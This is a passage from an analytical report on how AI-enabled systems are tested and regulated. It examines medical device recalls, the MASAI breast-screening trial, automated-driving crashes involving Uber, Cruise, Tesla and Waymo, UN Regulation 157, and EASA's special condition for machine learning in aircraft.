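The study's definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it excludes patients whose sepsis nobody noticed. An alert could also prompt a doctor to place those orders, making the alert more likely to be counted as correct, although the recorded rates of sepsis didn't change after the new model arrived. The researchers didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

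Organisations have been slow to replace the old model. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results appeared, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

### Recalls and missing clinical studies

The FDA records a recall in its database when a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a device already on the market. If a lack of clinical testing leads to worse devices, clinically untested devices should have more recalls than tested ones.

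*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices with the database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls between them, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies.

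The effect of listing suggests that recalls depend on more than quality. Lee and colleagues think pressure from investors may lead companies to launch too early. Listed companies may also simply sell more units, giving users more chances to find faults. The study adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for whether the product included hardware, even though some recalls were for physical hazards that a clinical test of an algorithm's accuracy might not have revealed.

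Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, did take hardware into account. Among the 903 devices they followed up to August 2024, the raw recall rates look like strong evidence for clinical studies:

| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Without one | 218 | 7.8% |
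| Study not mentioned either way | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Much of the difference disappeared after adjustment. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. Devices whose documents didn't mention a study had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with one, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect. Ren and colleagues still describe this as a higher risk because they set their threshold at an 80% probability of an increase. Hardware was the clearest factor and raised the rate about 4.5 times.

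Ren and colleagues adjusted for earlier reports of problems with each device, which may also have hidden part of a real effect. If poor testing leads to problems that then lead to a recall, comparing devices with the same problems leaves some of the harm from poor testing out of the estimate. The two studies also used much of the same data, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Together they make it plausible that untested devices have more recalls, but they can't establish how much a clinical study would reduce the risk.

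A low recall rate isn't reassuring either, because a recall can happen only after somebody notices a fault. Hospitals used the first Epic model for about three years before outside researchers published the Michigan results.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

Breast screening provides some of the strongest evidence for medical AI. In the MASAI trial, a public screening programme in Sweden randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with an AI system called Transpara. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The software also gave the radiologists decision support, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

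The fallback in this design is that at least one radiologist reads every mammogram and can still find a cancer that the software scored low. But a second reader might catch a cancer that the first one missed, so the trial had to find out whether fewer second readings meant more missed cancers.

The researchers first checked safety after 80,033 women had taken part. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, or roughly 244 cancers against 204 in groups of about 40,000. Chance alone can produce a gap of about 40, so the difference was just short of statistical significance, but the result gave good reason to believe that detection had not fallen. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

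Later results were better. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which are discovered between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed clear and are the best available sign of what screening missed. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the decrease could be due to chance, and the trial's aim was to rule out a substantial increase. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, a statistically significant gain, and specificity was 98.5% in both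 groups.

The MASAI trial tested the software and the radiologists together, on ordinary patients, against the care those patients would otherwise have received. Few developers could run a trial like this for every product. Cancer is so rare among screened women that the first result was uncertain even with 80,000 participants.

The result applies only to the workflow tested. A clinic that let the software dismiss low-scoring mammograms without a human reader would lose the fallback and couldn't rely on this trial. A country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram couldn't rely on it either, because its usual practice differs from the one the trial used for comparison.

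It also applies only to version 1.7 of the software, which the trial used. A later study of stored mammograms compared versions 1.7 and 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share hardly changed, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The update therefore seems better at sending known cancers to two readers, but no better at flagging those that screening had missed. A clinic could reasonably accept the update on this evidence without a new trial, provided it keeps counting interval cancers afterwards.

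## How far automated driving and aviation meet the guidance

Less is public about how companies test automated cars than about how they test medical devices. US carmakers don't have to publish summaries like the FDA's, so the best public evidence on their checks comes from investigations after something has gone wrong. Investigators can explain one failure second by second, but they don't examine the trips that go well, so their findings can't show how often a system fails.

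### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system, and one employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

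| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Drove at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Kept going |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | Kept going |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Kept going |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane | Kept going |
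| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | Kept going |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Kept going |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Recognised an emergency, but held off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |

The system reported no sensor fault and tracked the woman until the impact. But whenever its label for her changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement and treated her as a new object, even though it had followed her for seconds. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because she was not at a crosswalk and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing elsewhere.

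The Uber car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber had designed the system to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the supervisor took over, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The system did not alert the supervisor when the delay began. If, after that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision without exceeding Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s², it would slow only gently, although hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

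The supervisor was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB gives her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and says that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of supervisors and lack of measures against automation complacency (the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works). It also lists the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

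Uber had removed the second employee from each test car and rarely reviewed the cabin video that would have revealed inattention. It also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own system was driving.

### What the missing checks might have changed

The NTSB did not assess Uber against the five checks, so any match between the checks and the crash is an inference. The match is clearest for the fallback. Uber relied on a person as the backup without doing enough to keep that person alert, and it disabled the Volvo's automatic braking system, which could have served as a second backup.

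The changing labels were also a sign that the system was unsure. The label had already changed twice by 3.9 seconds before the impact, when the car was 74 metres away. At its speed, and within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the system could brake, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It could have started braking up to 1.6 seconds later and still stopped in time.

Concluding that the car should have braked after two label changes would be hindsight, because labels may have kept changing for many harmless objects on every trip, and braking for all of them would also have been dangerous. Keeping the record of an object's movement when its label changed would have caused little unnecessary braking, and Uber made that change after the crash.

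The one-second delay is easier to judge. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the system recognised the emergency, it would have hit the woman at about 27 mph instead of 39, assuming the brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond. She might have survived at that speed. Uber later changed this rule as well, so that the system brakes to reduce the severity of a crash it can't avoid.

The guidance available in 2018 would have been of limited help. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, already existed, but Werling and colleagues point out that it assumes the specification is safe and deals only with departures from it. In their example, if nobody has written a requirement for the car to adapt to bad road surfaces such as potholes, applying the standard won't reveal the omission. Uber had the same kind of gap for people crossing outside crosswalks. ISO 21448, UL 4600 and AMLAS, which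 are better suited to finding such gaps, came later.

The gap was foreseeable even without a standard. At the NTSB's request, the city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians in one day on a 500-foot stretch of the road that has no sidewalk. A nearby musical event probably raised the number, and the count does not show how many people crossed, but pedestrians were clearly not rare there.

Uber did not have to follow any guidance on automated driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, had invited companies to submit safety self-assessments but did not require them. Arizona did not review test plans before companies put cars on the road. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving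 themselves, most of them minor, and that the state had collected no safety information from the companies. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them. A reviewer who could refuse a permit would probably have asked what would happen if the supervisor looked away.

### When the fallback does the harm

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise recalled its cars to change the software, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

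Pulling over is a sensible response to many minor crashes, so a test of whether the car could do it would have given a reassuring result. The missing test was whether the car could recognise when to stay where it was. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that would cover this, counting a switch to a fallback as successful only if it happens in time and creates no new hazard for anyone inside or outside the vehicle. Three of them work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

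The scale runs from T0, a seamless fallback, to T3, no working fallback. The company compares the class it designed for with the class that tests support in a particular scene. If a car designed for T1 achieves only T2 when the hard shoulder is blocked, the company has to qualify its claim, test further or restrict the operational design domain (ODD). The scheme requires a lower confidence bound and a sample size with every claim, which is stricter than most of the guidance. However, the thresholds between classes still have to be worked out for each kind of vehicle and scene.

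UL 4600 had existed for three years when the collision happened, but it did not bind Cruise. Following it would have required Cruise to make an argument about the fallback. That argument might not have covered a person trapped under the car, because somebody would have had to think of that situation first. California could withdraw Cruise's permits, which Arizona had been less prepared to do in 2018, but it did so only after someone had been hurt.

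### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software meant to detect when conditions such as glare have degraded the cameras' view and warn the driver. This is the kind of failure detection the guidance calls for.

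In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software works in reduced visibility. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or it warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

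The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. With so few cases, the share it would affect in the long run could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also suspects there were more crashes, because for part of the period they could not be identified consistently from Tesla's data.

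In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. The agency has not concluded that there is a defect, and no recall appears to have followed by November 2026.

Tesla had to report crashes to NHTSA, but it did not have to follow the guidance on detecting failures. Following it might not have been enough, because a company can satisfy a general request for failure detection by installing a detector, and Tesla had one. A useful requirement would also specify how early the warning must come. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 104 metres to stop. If the manufacturer had to show that the warning comes while the cameras can still see that far, a test with artificial glare could reveal a late warning.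 It is impossible to tell from the public record whether such a requirement would have prevented the death.

The driver is also a weaker backup here than in most situations, because low sun can dazzle the driver and the camera at the same time. Radar, which Tesla phased out, would still detect a vehicle ahead.

*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reports further deaths in crashes where federal records list one of Tesla's two systems as engaged. Being engaged does not mean the system caused the crash. Parts of the records are redacted, so the public can't check whether the cause was visibility, the driver or something else.

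### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, operates cars with nobody at the wheel. Some of these cars have broken a rule much older than any guidance on AI, which requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a news report about one such violation, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

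NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then set off again too early, so failing to see the bus does not seem to have been the main problem. Waymo also mentions features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. Two sensible requirements, staying out of the bus's way and waiting for it, probably conflicted, and better pictures of buses would not fix that.

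Waymo updated the software in all affected cars by November 2025 and filed a formal recall in December, but the violations continued. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, among others. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA said it had opened a query into whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date.

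Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging but hard to interpret, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires somebody to record the violation. Nobody has published how many stopped school buses the cars encountered, so the 19 violations in Austin can't be turned into a rate. To show with 95% confidence that its cars commit a violation in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation. It could collect some of these on a closed road with a hired bus.

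This case differs from the other three because the rule was binding and precise enough for a tester to write the property and the pass mark on one line. But even a clear law doesn't ensure that the developer tests against it. The weak point was the check after the update. Advice to validate a new version before release might have helped if Waymo had tested that version against enough different bus stops.

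### Driverless cars and human drivers

These violations don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company's chief safety officer says its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Waymo's researchers reported a similar reduction in a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025). Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, the cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries.

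The company that made the comparison has an interest in the result, although outsiders can check the crash reports behind it. The figure for human drivers is an estimate, because police records leave out many minor crashes and researchers have to correct for them. The results apply only to the cities and roads where the cars drove, not to snow or country lanes.

The 56.7 million miles are too few to compare the fleet's death rate with human drivers', and well below the 300 million death-free miles calculated earlier. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous would have a 57% chance of causing none.

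An average can also hide a particular weakness. A car may hit far fewer pedestrians overall and still be worse than most drivers at stopping for school buses, because these encounters are a tiny share of its driving. The good crash rate is a reason to keep the cars on the road while Waymo fixes the fault, perhaps with restrictions near schools. Axios reports a demand that the cars avoid schools at pick-up and drop-off times, which would remove most of the risk with little disruption to the service.

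Tesla has made similar claims for FSD with weaker support. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the company's statistics misleading and incomplete. The senator is a political critic of Tesla, but his complaint about gaps in NHTSA's data fits what the agency found in its visibility investigation. FSD's crash rate also measures the software and an attentive driver together, so even a sound comparison would not show how safely the software drives alone.

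### Rules with numbers in them

UL 4600 leaves the thresholds to the developer. UN Regulation 157, which dates from 2020 and covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, fixes several of them. Authorities in the countries that apply it can refuse to approve a car that fails. The United States is not among them. The rules include:

- The car must not hit an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses its path at up to 5 km/h, when it is travelling at up to 60 km/h.
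- If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself.
- The car must avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead of it, provided that the driver of that vehicle leaves a minimum gap.

The regulation defines this gap by the time to collision, which is the distance between the vehicles divided by the difference in their speeds, v. The automated car has to avoid a crash if

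time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

and if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If the other vehicle is 30 km/h slower, the limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. An assessor can therefore determine whether a particular collision breaks the rule. With UL 4600, the assessor would first have to debate with the developer what a reasonable gap was.

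Such numbers are possible because the regulation covers a narrow task. It applies to roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned, and at first it allowed speeds of no more than 60 km/h. The Uber car was going about 70 km/h on a city street, so the pedestrian rule would not have applied to it, even in a country that uses the regulation. A car can also meet the rule's threshold on very few tests. Avoiding a dummy in all five runs on a test track is enough, but a car that fails one time in three has a 13% chance of doing that. Approval authorities therefore also examine the manufacturer's safety analysis.

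The UN forum for vehicle rules has since drawn up a broader regulation for automated driving. Because no list of track tests could cover every town, it relies more on a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, and monitoring after sale. It gives developers back much of the freedom they have under UL 4600, but also gives an authority the power to refuse approval.

US carmakers still certify their own vehicles. On 3 September 2026, Tesla started commercial service in Austin with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine how far Tesla's certification depended on deciding that some standards don't apply to a car without those controls. The audit concerns the certification process and is not a finding that the car is unsafe. But a Cybercab's passengers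 can't take over the driving, so a warning like the one in FSD would be useless, and the car needs a fallback that works without them.

### Aviation's special condition

Aviation has far more detailed guidance than driving but very few learned components to apply it to. After applicants proposed building deep neural networks into aircraft systems, EASA responded with *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). This document is a special condition, a requirement that an authority adds when its existing rules don't cover a new feature. It supplements the rules for small aeroplanes, which EASA considered inadequate for explaining AI systems and assessing their ethics.

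Under the special condition, an applicant must show that it meets every applicable objective in the first issue of the Concept Paper, published in December 2021. That issue covers only Level 1, where the system assists a person. The Concept Paper is otherwise advisory, but the special condition makes it a condition of this applicant's approval. The UK Civil Aviation Authority has posted the same text on its consultation website, with a cover sheet directing readers to UK law.

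The special condition has no means of compliance. The applicant knows which objectives to meet but not which methods EASA will accept, and has to agree on those with the agency during the project. This is most awkward for objectives that researchers can't yet fully satisfy, such as those on representative data.

There seems to be no public list of approved learned components with their criticality and operating conditions, so it is hard to find out what has been approved. The special condition doesn't name the products that prompted it. EASA's September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities lists uses that people are exploring, such as assistance for pilots and air traffic controllers, predictive maintenance and analysis of safety data, but no approved product. Since EASA excludes the two strictest assurance levels, any approval under its current approach must be for a less critical function.

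Aviation organisations may already use learned software on the ground, where the approval process is less formal. EASA advises authorities to identify where organisations already use or propose AI in safety-related activities, including in the authorities' own work. This advice suggests that regulators lack a complete overview.

### Prevented harm or delayed use

The guidance on driving did little to prevent the failures described above, because it was voluntary, vague or not yet written. Aviation is a better test of strict guidance, but aircraft use so few learned components that an accident-free record would be weak evidence that the guidance works.

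Delaying a system can also lead to deaths. EASA acknowledges that some AI applications have a demonstrable safety benefit that conventional methods could not provide. The figures in the following example are invented, and nobody has published real ones. Suppose a warning system for small aircraft would prevent two fatal accidents a year. Delaying it three years for extra checks would then allow six accidents. If the checks had a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause 20 accidents, they would prevent two on average, and the delay would do more harm than good. With a 40% chance, they would prevent eight on average and be worthwhile.

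Regulators such as EASA could report how many applicants have proposed learned components, how many gave up, how long the others waited and which faults the checks uncovered, without naming the companies. A flaw that an applicant found only because of a data objective would be direct evidence that the guidance prevents harm. If most of the delay came from arguments about which methods were acceptable, regulators would have a reason to publish means of compliance sooner.

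For driving, the most useful addition would be exposure data. Crash reports record failures, but judging a check also requires knowing how often the system handled the same situation safely. NHTSA would need to know how many miles Teslas drove into low sun and how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered, before and after each update. The companies probably have much of this data in their logs, although Tesla's trouble identifying its own crashes suggests that some of it would take work to extract.
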